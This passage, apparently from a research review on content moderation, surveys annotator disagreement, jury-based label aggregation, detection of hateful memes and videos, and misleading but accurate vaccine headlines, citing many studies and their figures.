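Annotators' race made less difference to their ratings than how racist their beliefs were. On average, Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators rated them 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly. In a second study with 173 annotators and 571 posts, people with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist.

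The ratings don't show why a reader answers "not racist". The reader may have missed what the question about white history month implies, or may have noticed and agreed with it. The scale for racist beliefs measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, so it is bound to pick out some readers who share the posts' assumptions. The distinction matters for a dataset of implied meanings because only a reader who missed the implication has read the post differently.

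People outside a targeted group sometimes see more harm in a post than members of that group do. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts, three from members of the group the post was about and three from outsiders. Many of the posts came with an invented conversation around them. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often found harm where members found none than the reverse, particularly in posts about women, Jewish people, Black people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw.

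Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same small LLM on different people's labels and measured how often it agreed with the targeted group. Agreement rose from 64.3% before training to 72.3% with outsiders' labels, 74.9% with majority labels from everyone, and 75.2% with the targeted group's labels. Most of the gain came from having human labels at all. Using only the targeted group's labels instead of the majority labels improved the result by about two posts in a test set of 669.

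Group membership is also an imprecise way to find people with relevant experience. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes varied attitudes to reclaimed slurs within the communities that reclaim them. For *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) wrote 30 posts about immigration, religion and gender that had no slurs and could pass for ordinary opinion. Half of their 104 annotators had direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated. Those annotators found the posts more relevant to their own lives than the other half did, but did not rate them as more harmful.

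A short conversation with a chatbot changed the ratings. Before seeing any posts, 60 of the annotators read about a local dispute and discussed with the chatbot how it related to their own lives. They rated 17.3% of posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5% among the 44 who had no such conversation. They also agreed with one another less, with an alpha of 0.066 against 0.111. Both values are close to chance, which is unsurprising because the researchers wrote the posts to divide people.

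Most annotators were sure of their reading. In a sample of their written explanations, about two-thirds in each group committed to a single one. The groups differed in the evidence they gave. Without the conversation, 41% relied only on the literal wording, compared with 12.5% with it. Munir and colleagues conclude that experience affects a reading only when something brings it to mind. The conversation may instead have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, though a hint would normally make people agree more. Either way, the same person may read a post differently on different days, and researchers can't predict when from recorded age, race and gender.

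### Majority, distribution or jury

Platforms still have to turn these readings into one decision. Suppose a town's community page shares a news story about a refugee hostel that opened a year ago, and somebody comments, "Funny, we never had to lock our bikes before last year." The comment doesn't mention refugees or theft. Suppose also that 100 people judge whether it accuses the refugees of stealing. Twenty of them are refugees or have refugees in their families, and 18 of those 20 see an accusation, compared with 24 of the other 80.

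| Method | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58 of 100 see no accusation | Leave up |
| Predicted distribution | 42% see an accusation | Send to a reviewer, if the platform reviews anything above 30% |
| Jury with six seats for refugees and their relatives and six for others | Typically 7 of 12 see an accusation | Remove |

All three methods use the same 100 opinions. They differ in what they do with the 42 people who saw an accusation.

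A majority vote discards the answers of the 42 people in the minority as noise. This is reasonable when those answers are mistakes, as when people mislabel photographs of cats and dogs. But here, nearly half of the 42 are among the 20 people with ties to refugees. They may have seen this kind of joke many times, or they may have started out more suspicious, and a majority vote doesn't show which explanation is right.

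The preference for the larger group can carry over into how researchers test LLMs. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether an LLM can replace human annotators. In simulations where annotators split into a larger and a smaller group with different views, an LLM that followed the larger group could pass even when it was somewhat less consistent than the humans. An LLM that followed the smaller group disagreed with most annotators, which lowered overall agreement, although the simulation did not define either group's view as correct.

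**A predicted distribution** includes the minority's reading. The model outputs "42% of readers will see an accusation" instead of "harmless", and the platform can choose its own threshold. But in *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object that the percentage leaves out who disagrees. The figure would still be 42% if the refugees had seen nothing wrong and all the objections had come from other people, and a platform might want to treat that case differently.

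**A jury** makes the choice of readers explicit. Somebody at the platform decides which kinds of people fill the 12 seats, and can reserve some of them according to the topic of the post. The method from Gordon and colleagues then has four steps:

1. Predict how every individual annotator in the training data would rate the new post.
2. Draw a jury at random from the annotators who fit the description of each seat.
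3. Take the jury's majority vote or, if the ratings are on a scale, its average.
4. Repeat this with many juries and report the result of the median one, along with how many juries disagreed with it.

For the comment about bikes, about 70% of juries with six refugee seats would have a majority for "accusation", and most of the rest would be tied. With only four such seats, the expected vote would be 6 to 6, so the decision to remove the comment depends on how two seats are assigned. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict. This shows the platform how much its choice of jury affects the verdict, but not how many seats refugees should have.

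Gordon and colleagues built a model that predicts how each person will rate a comment's toxicity. It combines a BERT-style language model with the kind of system that predicts which films a customer will like. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated from 0 to 4, each person rating at least 20. Its predictions for individual people were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone. For Black annotators, the new model was off by 0.65 points and the ordinary classifier by 1.12.

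A version that used people's race, gender, politics and similar traits, but not their individual identities, was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning each person's rating habits. This fits the findings of Munir and colleagues, and it explains why the jury method models individuals even when the platform fills the jury seats by group.

The researchers asked 18 volunteer moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to each design a jury, and analyzed 16 of the results. On average, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times as high in these juries as in the training data. The juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The study cannot establish that the new verdicts were better, because its method assumes there is no neutral set of readers to check them against.

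A recent simulation gives some support to reserving extra seats on moderation teams. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used 16,221 Americans' opinions on whether to remove comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They assembled simulated moderation teams from these people, removed the comments that the teams rejected, and calculated how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. When the share of women on the team fell from 90% to 10%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

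Even when teams matched the US population, Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users still got the smallest reductions. When five people voted on each comment, Black users did worse than white users until about 60% of the pool was Black. Chen and Lee had to estimate many of these votes because no five people had rated all the same comments. The comments included a lot of open abuse, so the size of the gap for implied harm alone is unknown.

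Predicting individual readers' judgments may be harder for implied meaning than for toxicity in general. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which teams predicted either the distribution of people's answers or each person's answer. None of the four tasks involved hate speech, but one was to decide whether a social media reply was ironic, which also depends on inference. On that task, the best system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline.

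The top three teams in the competition all predicted each annotator's answers first, then added them up to get the distribution. The winning team used an LLM, and found that examples of an annotator's earlier answers helped a great deal, while demographic details hardly helped at all. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so, as Leonardelli and colleagues point out, the results can't show how well these systems would predict the answers of people who weren't in the training data. This limitation matters for moderation because most people who read posts on a platform have never labelled one for a researcher.

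## Harm implied by combining images, video and text

The meaning of the comment "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that" depends on the photograph above it. A meme is a picture with a short caption that people copy and adapt. Its author chooses both the picture and the caption, and can make an insult by combining two that are harmless on their own.

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) pairs the caption "look how many people love you" with a picture of a tumbleweed. Readers conclude that nobody does. If the caption named a nationality instead of "you", the meme would insult a whole group.

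A filter that checks the caption and the picture separately will flag neither. Adding their scores doesn't help, as these four combinations show.

| | Picture of a tumbleweed | Picture of a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| "Look how many people love you" | Insult | Compliment |
| "Look how many people hate you" | Harmless | Insult |

A filter that adds a caption score to a picture score and flags any meme whose total exceeds a threshold cannot classify all four memes correctly. The two insults together use each caption and each picture once, and so do the two harmless memes, so both pairs have the same combined total. If both insults exceed the threshold, at least one harmless meme must too. To classify all four correctly, a filter has to take into account which caption appears with which picture.

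### The Hateful Memes Challenge

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a dataset of 10,000 memes around matched hateful and harmless examples. They started with more than a million images from public social media groups, discarded memes that contained slurs, and rebuilt the others with stock photographs. Trained annotators then rated each meme and, when they found one hateful, looked for a different picture or caption that would make it harmless.

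In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined, and another 40% are harmless memes made by changing the picture or the caption. Half of the test memes are hateful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Who or what judged the memes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best model that saw only the picture | 52.7% |
| Model that saw only the caption | 62.8% |
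| Average of separate picture and caption scores | 63.2% |
| Best model that processed both together | 69.5% |
| People | 84.7% |

Averaging separate scores for the picture and the text was barely better than ignoring the picture. The best model scored 15 points below trained annotators, who themselves disagreed with about 15% of the expert-checked labels.

Later in 2020, more than 3,000 people entered a public competition to improve on these models. According to DrivenData's *Hateful Memes*, the top five entries reached 70–75% accuracy on a new test set. By September 2026, Xu, Wang and colleagues had trained a small model to 83.5% accuracy (*Learn Before You Judge*), about one point below the human accuracy reported in 2020.

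The gap has nearly closed for models trained on this dataset, but the skill doesn't transfer well between datasets. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) took four classifiers trained to find hate in memes about LGBTQ+ people and tested them on the Hateful Memes dataset, where their accuracy was between 55% and 61%.

General models not trained for the task vary widely in accuracy. On 354 memes about COVID-19, the same study measured 78.8% accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6, 69.5% for GPT-5.5, 68.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61.8% for Kimi K2.6. A much smaller classifier trained on similar memes reached 88.0%. The general models had only a one-sentence definition of harm, which included anything with "the potential to cause harm", so some of their errors may come from applying a different standard of harm. Newer versions may do better.

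### Describing, inferring and deciding

Many real memes refer to an old television show or a politician, so a model may misclassify one because it lacks that background knowledge. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, built a test that doesn't require such knowledge. They generated pictures with an image model and added short captions. One picture shows a person eating with chopsticks, captioned "strange food tastes", which the annotators took as an insult to East Asian people and their food. A similar scene captioned "lunch break" is harmless. The set has 659 harmful memes and 971 harmless ones, and covers hate speech, physical harm, pornography and fraud.

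The researchers first tested seven vision-language models (LLMs that also accept pictures) on 96 of these memes. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 81.1, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, while six open models scored between 45.9 and 67.3. The open models caught at least 87% of the harmful memes but wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless memes but missed 27% of the harmful ones.

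In a stricter test, models judged both a harmful meme and its harmless counterpart, and scored only if they got both right. The best result was about 35% of pairs on the generated memes and about 25% on Hateful Memes, where 25% is the rate expected from random guessing.

Saha and colleagues then trained three of the smaller open models to answer in three steps:

1. Describe what the picture shows and what the caption says.
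2. Infer what the caption implies when it appears with this picture.
3. Decide whether the meme is harmful, and explain how the combination causes the harm.

The training began with ordinary labelled examples. After that, the model wrote eight answers for each meme, and software scored them and adjusted the model to make the better ones more likely. The score for an answer was:

reward = verdict + 0.4 × *c* × reasoning

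The verdict term is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. A small LLM sets the reasoning term, from 0 to 1, by checking whether the answer links something specific in the picture to specific words, relies on evidence from its own description, and reaches a verdict that follows. The factor *c* is 1 for a right verdict and 0.25 for a wrong one. An answer with a reasoning score of 0.9 gets 1.36 if it is right and −0.91 if it is wrong. A right answer with a reasoning score of 0 gets 1.

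The LLM that grades the reasoning isn't given the picture, so it can't check whether the description is accurate. A model could misdescribe the picture, reason consistently from the mistake and still get full marks for reasoning.

The table compares ways of training one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Each figure is the model's average F1 on unseen memes from the dataset it was trained on.

| Training | Generated memes | Hateful Memes | COVID-19 memes | Political memes |
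|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 53.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 |
| Labels | 90.0 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 |
| Labels with explanations to imitate | 78.4 | 61.9 | 38.3 | 54.3 |
| Reward for the verdict | 95.8 | 77.9 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasoning | 96.9 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 67.7 |

Imitating explanations made the model worse on three of the four datasets. In one case, it correctly described a printer producing $100 bills and the caption "look like a million bucks", but read the meme as a message of "financial empowerment" and missed the reference to counterfeiting. Xu and colleagues found a similar result on Hateful Memes, where a model trained to explain before deciding was 72.0% accurate, compared with 75.6% for one trained on labels alone.

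The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar datasets. Saha and colleagues trained the three models on each dataset in turn and tested them on the other three. For models trained on any dataset except the Hateful Memes, the full method beat training on labels in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points. It did worse in seven of the nine comparisons where models were trained on the Hateful Memes, perhaps because that dataset's labels are inconsistent. Even the Qwen model that scored 96.9 on the generated memes reached only 59 to 65 on the other datasets.

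Grading the reasoning doesn't seem to explain the better transfer. For models trained on the generated memes, rewarding the reasoning as well as the verdict changed the average score on unfamiliar datasets by between −1.5 and +0.1 points. But it made the explanations slightly better, according to a different LLM that compared them with human ones.

### What video adds

A video can also use tone of voice, music or editing to imply an insult that would not appear in a transcript. A speaker can say "what a lovely neighborhood" with obvious contempt. An editor can put circus music under footage of a religious procession, or cut from a politician praising "our hardworking civil servants" to a sleeping sloth.

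Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,110 short videos for *Beyond the Explicit* from six platforms, including Douyin, Instagram and X. Ten annotators found the videos by browsing feeds and searching for keywords, and deliberately included harmless videos that resembled harmful ones. Three annotators labelled each video independently, and seven of the ten voted on disputed cases. In a sample of 1,600 videos, agreement between annotators was 0.82 on Fleiss' kappa, which is like Cohen's kappa but works with more than two annotators.

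The researchers' detection method uses Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, with instructions that divide the judgement into two rounds:

1. Software takes 60 evenly spaced frames from the video. An audio model transcribes the speech and describes the speaker's emotion and any notable sounds.
2. In the first round, Qwen3-VL uses all this to choose a likely category.
3. In the second round, it receives detailed rules and examples for that category, checks the evidence again, and gives a final label with an explanation.

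The table shows F1 for each category, with Qwen3-VL on its own and with the full method.

| Category | Videos in the dataset | Qwen3-VL alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 493 | 69.1 | 80.8 |
| Superstition and misinformation | 647 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Violence, pornography and terror | 1,484 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| Misleading values | 566 | 25.1 | 55.3 |
| Harmless | 3,920 | 60.3 | 95.6 |

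The full method was 91.1% accurate on the simpler question of whether a video was harmful at all, compared with 74.3% for Qwen3-VL alone. A BERT classifier that used only the transcripts reached 78.9%, so the spoken words alone were often enough to classify a video correctly.

"Misleading values" is the main category for implied harm. In one example, the on-screen text, sound and pictures together present pregnancy as a reason for a man to avoid responsibility, which makes abandoning a partner seem normal. The full method found only 73 of the 172 test videos in this category, though 79% of the videos it assigned to the category belonged there.

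The category is also the most open to dispute. Li and colleagues based their definitions on research, platforms' rules and official guidelines, including those of China's broadcasting regulator. A filter trained to detect "distorted" or "inappropriate" values under these definitions could also remove opinions that other people consider legitimate.

The second round accounts for only part of the improvement on misleading values. F1 was 49.6 with a single round and 48.9 with two rounds but no descriptions of emotion or sounds. Both are almost double the score of Qwen3-VL alone. The examples in the instructions may explain much of the rest.

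Tone mattered more for detecting discrimination. Removing the descriptions of emotion lowered F1 for that category from 80.8 to 70.8, and removing the descriptions of sounds lowered it to 75.5. Li and colleagues didn't test music or editing separately. Sixty frames cover a one-minute video at one frame per second, so a very quick cut could fall between two of them.

The method also worked, without any changes, on an older dataset of 1,083 videos from the platform BitChute. It was 85.0% accurate at identifying hate, compared with 78.1% for Qwen3-VL alone. That dataset doesn't separate implied from explicit hate.

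### Failures of perception, knowledge and inference

Xu and colleagues' model missed a meme that pairs a caption about "vegetable soup" with a picture of two people with intellectual disabilities in a kitchen. The caption uses "vegetable" to demean them. A model could miss this meme by failing to detect the disability, by failing to represent the word's use as an insult, or by failing to connect the two. Xu and colleagues' model failed to detect the disability.

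None of these studies measures how many of a model's errors on harmful memes come from each of the three causes, but some of their results give a rough idea. Saha and colleagues had an LLM compare six open models' explanations with human ones. Each model described the picture and the caption adequately for at least 87.5% of the generated memes, but explained why the combination was harmful or harmless for only 52% to 76%, depending on the model and the prompt. On these memes, the models failed at inference more often than at perception. The percentages include memes that the models judged correctly, so they aren't shares of errors.

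Perception is probably a bigger problem with real photographs than with pictures generated for a test, because real photographs are less tidy. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) describes another hateful meme that a model missed, this time because the model had trouble interpreting a swimmer's disabled body. A better description of the picture would help here, but more cultural knowledge would not.

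Saha and colleagues removed memes that depended on a particular culture, so their test can't measure failures of knowledge. *MemeCULT-1K* (2026), a test that uses South Asian memes, defines these as cases where the model sees the picture and reads the text correctly but doesn't recognize a reference, such as one to a regional festival. *MemeReaCon* (2025) tested whether models understood memes, but not whether they could detect harm. Missed cultural references made up 19.8% of errors by models trained to reason about images, and ignoring the post or comments around the meme accounted for another 22.5%. Among ordinary vision-language models, ignoring that context accounted for 41.7% of errors.

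Teaching a model background knowledge can considerably improve its detection of hateful memes. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to look up relevant facts on Wikipedia and write notes about each training meme. Training a model on these notes before training it on the labels raised its accuracy on the Hateful Memes dataset from 75.6% to 81.9%. But the notes also explained how the picture and caption worked together, and GPT-4o had the correct label when it wrote them. The model may therefore have learned to make better inferences as well as learning more facts.

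Inference can also go wrong when a filter draws too many connections between pictures. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested a filter on sets of pictures that are harmless individually. In some sets, the filter linked innocent objects into stories about illegal trade or hidden explosives. It also missed a set that the researchers considered unsafe, because it mistook pills and a digital scale for confectionery packaging.

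## Accurate statements and questions that suggest false claims

Two true sentences can together suggest a false claim, much as a harmless picture and a harmless caption can combine into an insult. For example, a post might say that a vaccine clinic opened on Monday and that a local teacher was dead by Wednesday. Readers may infer that the vaccine killed her, but the post never states this. Because the link is an implicature, a fact-checker who looked up both events would find nothing to correct.

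In early 2021, a Chicago Tribune headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was investigating why. "Healthy" makes an ordinary illness seem unlikely, and "two weeks after" suggests the vaccine as the cause.

A headline about a death after vaccination can be accurate and still suggest that the vaccine caused it, because it leaves out how often healthy people die anyway. Suppose a country vaccinates 10 million healthy adults, and 1 in 1,000 of them would die in an ordinary year. About 385 would then die within two weeks of their injection even if the vaccine harmed nobody (10,000,000 × 0.001 ÷ 26). Newspapers could truthfully report each of those deaths, and readers could reasonably conclude that the vaccine was dangerous.

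Sometimes a false suggestion depends on one missing fact. If the teacher never went near the clinic, adding the word "unvaccinated" would remove the suggestion. Readers also draw conclusions from the omission itself, as the employer in Grice's example did when a reference mentioned only the student's English and attendance. In a series of experiments, Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske (*The innuendo effect*) found that when a speaker gave only positive information about someone and left out a quality that mattered, listeners inferred that the person lacked it.

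Conclusions like these can be hard to change. Pacific Standard's *The Danger of Impartial Reporting* (2016) describes experiments at Kent State University in which people read a news report about a theft from a house. One version blamed the homeowner's son, and another left readers to draw their own conclusions. People held more firmly to conclusions they had reached on their own, even when they were wrong.

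### Questions and denials

A question in a headline can make readers think worse of a person without making a claim. In *Incrimination through Innuendo* (1981), Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues compared headlines that accused a person of wrongdoing, asked whether the person was guilty, or denied it. Direct accusations left the worst impression, but questions and denials also hurt readers' opinion of the person. Innuendo had an effect even when it came from a source with little credibility.

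Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) looked for the reason in a related study, *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*. They suggest that listeners apply Grice's maxim of Quality to questions and therefore assume that someone who asks "Did Maxwell strike his teacher?" has some evidence against Maxwell.

In their first experiment, 155 male students judged a woman's personality, most of them after hearing part of a taped interview. Some heard only the interviewer's questions, which were about either sociable behavior, such as livening up a party, or shyness. On a scale from 1 (introverted) to 7 (extroverted), students who heard only the questions about sociable behavior rated her 4.98, and those who heard only the questions about shyness rated her 3.77. Students who heard neither questions nor answers rated her 4.40. The students who heard only questions recognized that these were biased but were still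 influenced by them. The more biased they thought the questions were, the more extreme their ratings tended to be.

In a second experiment, with 198 students, the researchers removed the reason for suspicion by telling some students that the interviewer had drawn her questions at random from a fishbowl. These students gave almost identical ratings for the two sets of questions, 4.10 and 4.12, while students who weren't told this gave ratings of 5.05 and 3.74. The information made little difference to students who also heard the interviewee's answers, because the questions had led her to describe herself as sociable or shy. These experiments concerned personality, not wrongdoing, but they suggest that a correction should address why somebody asked the question. For example, saying that a reporter had no evidence for the suggestion may work better than saying that the answer is no.

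Denials cause trouble partly because they repeat the accusation. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which more than 900 Americans read mock social media posts about fictional politicians. When one post accused a politician of misconduct and a second refuted the accusation, participants still rated that politician lower than politicians who had not been accused. The effect was about half as large after 20 to 30 minutes but was still present two days later. It also appeared when participants correctly remembered both the accusation and the refutation, so forgetting doesn't fully explain it.

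Earlier experiments conflict on whether refutations work, so a platform can't count on them. In one that Cohen and colleagues cite, a retraction completely undid the effect of an accusation against someone who wasn't a politician.

### Which headlines changed people's minds about vaccines

The largest study of misleading but accurate content is *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. They reasoned that a post can change behavior widely only if many people see it and it persuades those who do, so they measured exposure with Facebook's data and persuasion with survey experiments.

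The vaccine news site VaccineNation describes two experiments. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Before and after, they reported how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine. A single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. Some pieces had much more effect than others, and being false was not enough to make a piece persuasive.

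The second experiment tested what makes a headline persuasive, using 10,122 Americans and 90 vaccine articles widely shared on Facebook. Other participants rated each headline on how surprising, plausible and familiar it was, which political party it favored, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the harm-or-help rating consistently predicted a headline's effect on vaccination intentions. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for suggested harm. Whether the headline came from a mainstream outlet or a low-quality site also made no significant difference.

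This is strong evidence that readers respond to the implied claim. A filter that checks only whether the stated claim is true would measure the less important property.

### Exposure multiplied by effect

Allen, Watts and Rand then examined 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that people had shared publicly more than 100 times on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. Americans viewed these links 2.7 billion times. Links that fact-checkers had flagged got 8.7 million of those views, or 0.3%. According to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota, more than 50 million people saw the Chicago Tribune article about the doctor, which got over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined.

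The researchers used their survey results to predict the effect of each link, then weighted it by the number of views. In outline, the calculation is:

change in intentions per user = sum over all links of (views × predicted effect per view) ÷ number of users

Facebook had about 233 million US users.

| | Flagged misinformation | Unflagged vaccine-skeptical links |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
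| Change in vaccination intentions per user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

The published figures are enough to check the first column. Flagged links got 0.037 views per user (8.7 ÷ 233). A change of −0.05 points per user is therefore about −1.3 points per view, close to the −1.5 points in the first experiment.

The unflagged links had 46 times the total effect of the flagged ones. If both had been equally persuasive per view, that would have taken about 400 million views of the unflagged links. The unflagged links were less persuasive, so they must have had more views than that. The Chicago Tribune article alone would have had a greater effect than all the flagged links combined if each view of it had just over a sixth of the effect of a view of flagged misinformation.

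Facebook showed links flagged as misinformation to fewer people, which is partly why they got so few views. It didn't do this to the accurate articles in the comparison. Nobody knows how many people the false posts would have reached otherwise, so these figures don't show that fact-checking was pointless.

Researchers tested only 130 headlines on people. Iyer (2024) notes in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* that a model predicted the effects for Facebook's links. Survey participants also looked at one headline and answered questions immediately, while Facebook users scroll past dozens. Weighting by views assumes that a tenth worrying headline affects a reader as much as the first. The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because the data covered only links, not photos, videos or text posts, but the other simplifications could easily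 have made it too high.

The comparison between flagged and unflagged links is more reliable than the total, because an error that inflated both estimates by the same factor would leave the ratio at 46. If only the estimate for unflagged links were too high, at twice the real effect, the true ratio would still be 23.

The inference from intentions to behavior is weaker because the researchers didn't observe whether any participant got vaccinated. The study estimates that without the vaccine-skeptical links, about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated. A fall of 2.3 percentage points among 233 million users means 5.4 million people no longer intend to get vaccinated, so the estimate implies that about 56% of them would otherwise have been vaccinated.

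### Misinfo Reaction Frames

To act on implied claims, a platform first has to identify them. Gabriel, Hallinan and colleagues (2021), in *Misinfo Reaction Frames*, adapted the idea behind Social Bias Frames to news. For each headline, annotators recorded:

- what the writer was implying,
- how readers would feel,
- what readers would do,
- how likely people were to read or share the article, from 1 to 5, and
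- whether the headline looked like real news or misinformation.

The dataset has 25,164 headlines and claims about COVID-19, climate change and cancer. One reported that Thai police had arrested a cat for breaking curfew. An annotator thought the writer was implying that governments are "ludicrous and obtuse." Given the same text, GPT-2 generated "animals can be dangerous", and T5 generated a statement that Thailand was enforcing lockdowns.

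Models did better at separating misinformation from real news. The best, a BERT model with extra training on tweets about COVID-19, had an F1 of 85, compared with 75 for the annotators. But that result is weak evidence of how well models detect accurate headlines that mislead. Many of the climate labels depended on whether the outlet was reliable, so a misleading headline from a trustworthy newspaper would have counted as real news. The researchers also discarded articles from outlets rated "sometimes reliable".

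The researchers also tested whether showing readers the implied statement would help them tell real news from misinformation. Annotators rated their trust in 196 headlines, then rated each one again after reading a sentence that began "The writer is implying that". If the sentences helped, trust would rise for real news and fall for misinformation, so the change in trust would correlate positively with the correct label.

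| Model that wrote the implied statement | Trust rose | Trust fell | Correlation with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 8.3% | 7.8% | 0.24 |
| T5-large | 7.7% | 9.8% | −0.03 |
| GPT-2 large | 9.7% | 13.1% | −0.04 |

Only the smallest of the three models helped readers distinguish real news from misinformation. With most of the models, readers tended to trust both less. The annotators liked the statements from T5-large, one of the larger models, best, so a statement that seems good may still not help. The annotators were also unusually skilled readers, because the researchers had removed anyone who correctly identified fewer than 70% of headlines in a trial.

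### Comparing the headline with the article

An annotator who sees only a headline can't tell whether the article supports the impression the headline gives. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore have an LLM describe what a reader would conclude from the headline and photograph, and then from the full article. They classify a headline as misleading if the article would substantially change the reader's view of what happened or what it means. In one example, the headline and photograph suggest a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article reports public concern that aggressive operations were affecting ordinary immigrants.

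The comparison matters because few people read the article. Li and colleagues cite research that found that people share more than 75% of links on social media without clicking on them.

Their dataset has 6,000 news previews, half of them misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labelled the previews independently, and the researchers kept only those that both models labelled the same way. Human annotators agreed with these labels more than 94% of the time, but the filtering removed the ambiguous cases that moderators would find hardest.

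| Model | Misleading previews caught | Other previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, version that reasons first | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 76% | 4% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 16% |

OMGuard is a version of the 8B model that the researchers trained to explain and judge the gap between the two readings. It caught the most misleading previews, but it might not be the best choice for a platform. If 5% of 1,000 previews were misleading, OMGuard would catch 44 of the 50 and wrongly flag 152 others, while the 235B model would catch 38 and wrongly flag 38 others.

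The models also rewrote misleading headlines, adding no more than three words. When OMGuard had to find the problem, explain it and fix it, it succeeded for 75% of the misleading previews, compared with about a quarter for the untrained 8B model. The success rate dropped to 17% when the researchers told a model that a headline was misleading without saying why.

About two-thirds of the misleading previews left out background or conditions that the article supplied, which suggests that a short addition can often fix the problem. Free rewriting fixed 88% of the previews in which the text created the false impression, but only 46% of those in which the photograph did.

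Every article leaves something out, so an omission alone is not a sign of dishonesty. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used an LLM to classify omissions in 1,000 English and Chinese news articles. Misinformation more often left out comparisons and the views of people affected, while real news more often left out complications. A filter that treated every omission as suspicious would also flag good journalism.

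### The objection from accurate journalism

The Chicago Tribune reported a real death and a real investigation, and its readers had good reason to want to know about both. If a new vaccine did have a rare, fatal side effect, the first accurate reports of it would look just like that article. A platform that suppressed such reports because they implied harm would be assuming that the investigation would find no harm. Some readers would also take the suppression as evidence of a cover-up.

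A rule against misleading implications would also be hard to apply fairly. To appeal, a publisher would have to argue about what readers will infer rather than show that a statement is true, and readers who start with different suspicions can reasonably disagree. Reporters might then avoid stories about drug side effects or police misconduct until an official body had reached a conclusion, even though early reporting sometimes prompts the official investigation.

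This is a strong argument against removing accurate articles, but a weaker one against measures that leave them up. The Facebook calculation suggests two such measures. Showing an article to fewer people reduces exposure, and adding context may reduce the effect of each view.

A context note is useful when readers lack background. Under the headline about the doctor, it could give the number of people vaccinated so far and the number of deaths that would normally occur in such a group, without disputing anything the newspaper reported. The note should explain the coincidence instead of just denying a link, since the experiments on refuted accusations show that people can stay suspicious after a denial. It also has to appear with the headline, because most people who share the link will never open it.

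Allen favors letting users do some of the fact-checking. In a University of Pennsylvania news release that CIDRAP quotes, she said that crowdsourced fact-checking "works surprisingly well" and could be a more democratic solution. She also recommends that platforms prioritize reviewing content from the people and organizations with the most followers, while balancing this against freedom of expression. A careful note on an article with 50 million views could matter more than thousands of notes on posts that hardly anyone sees.

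Reduced promotion is more reliable in one respect, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading or believing a note. By the formula above, halving an article's views would halve its estimated effect on vaccination. But it would also halve the audience for a true report, and the publisher might never find out. Reducing promotion is easier to defend when the platform's own recommendations gave an alarming headline its huge audience, and when the platform tells the publisher and allows an appeal.

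Publishers can also fix a headline before anyone sees it. Li and colleagues propose their system as both an aid for newsrooms and a screening tool for platforms, though they warn that a rewritten headline can introduce its own bias. An editor who knows the story can reject a bad suggestion, but on a platform a wrong correction would appear beside an accurate article, and OMGuard's false alarm rate suggests this would happen often.

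## Human reviewers and the rules they apply to implied meaning

A platform's reviewer usually cannot ask the author what a post means and has only the post, the written rules and whatever the screen shows around it. The reviewer may never have heard of the event the post alludes to.

### What a reviewer sees

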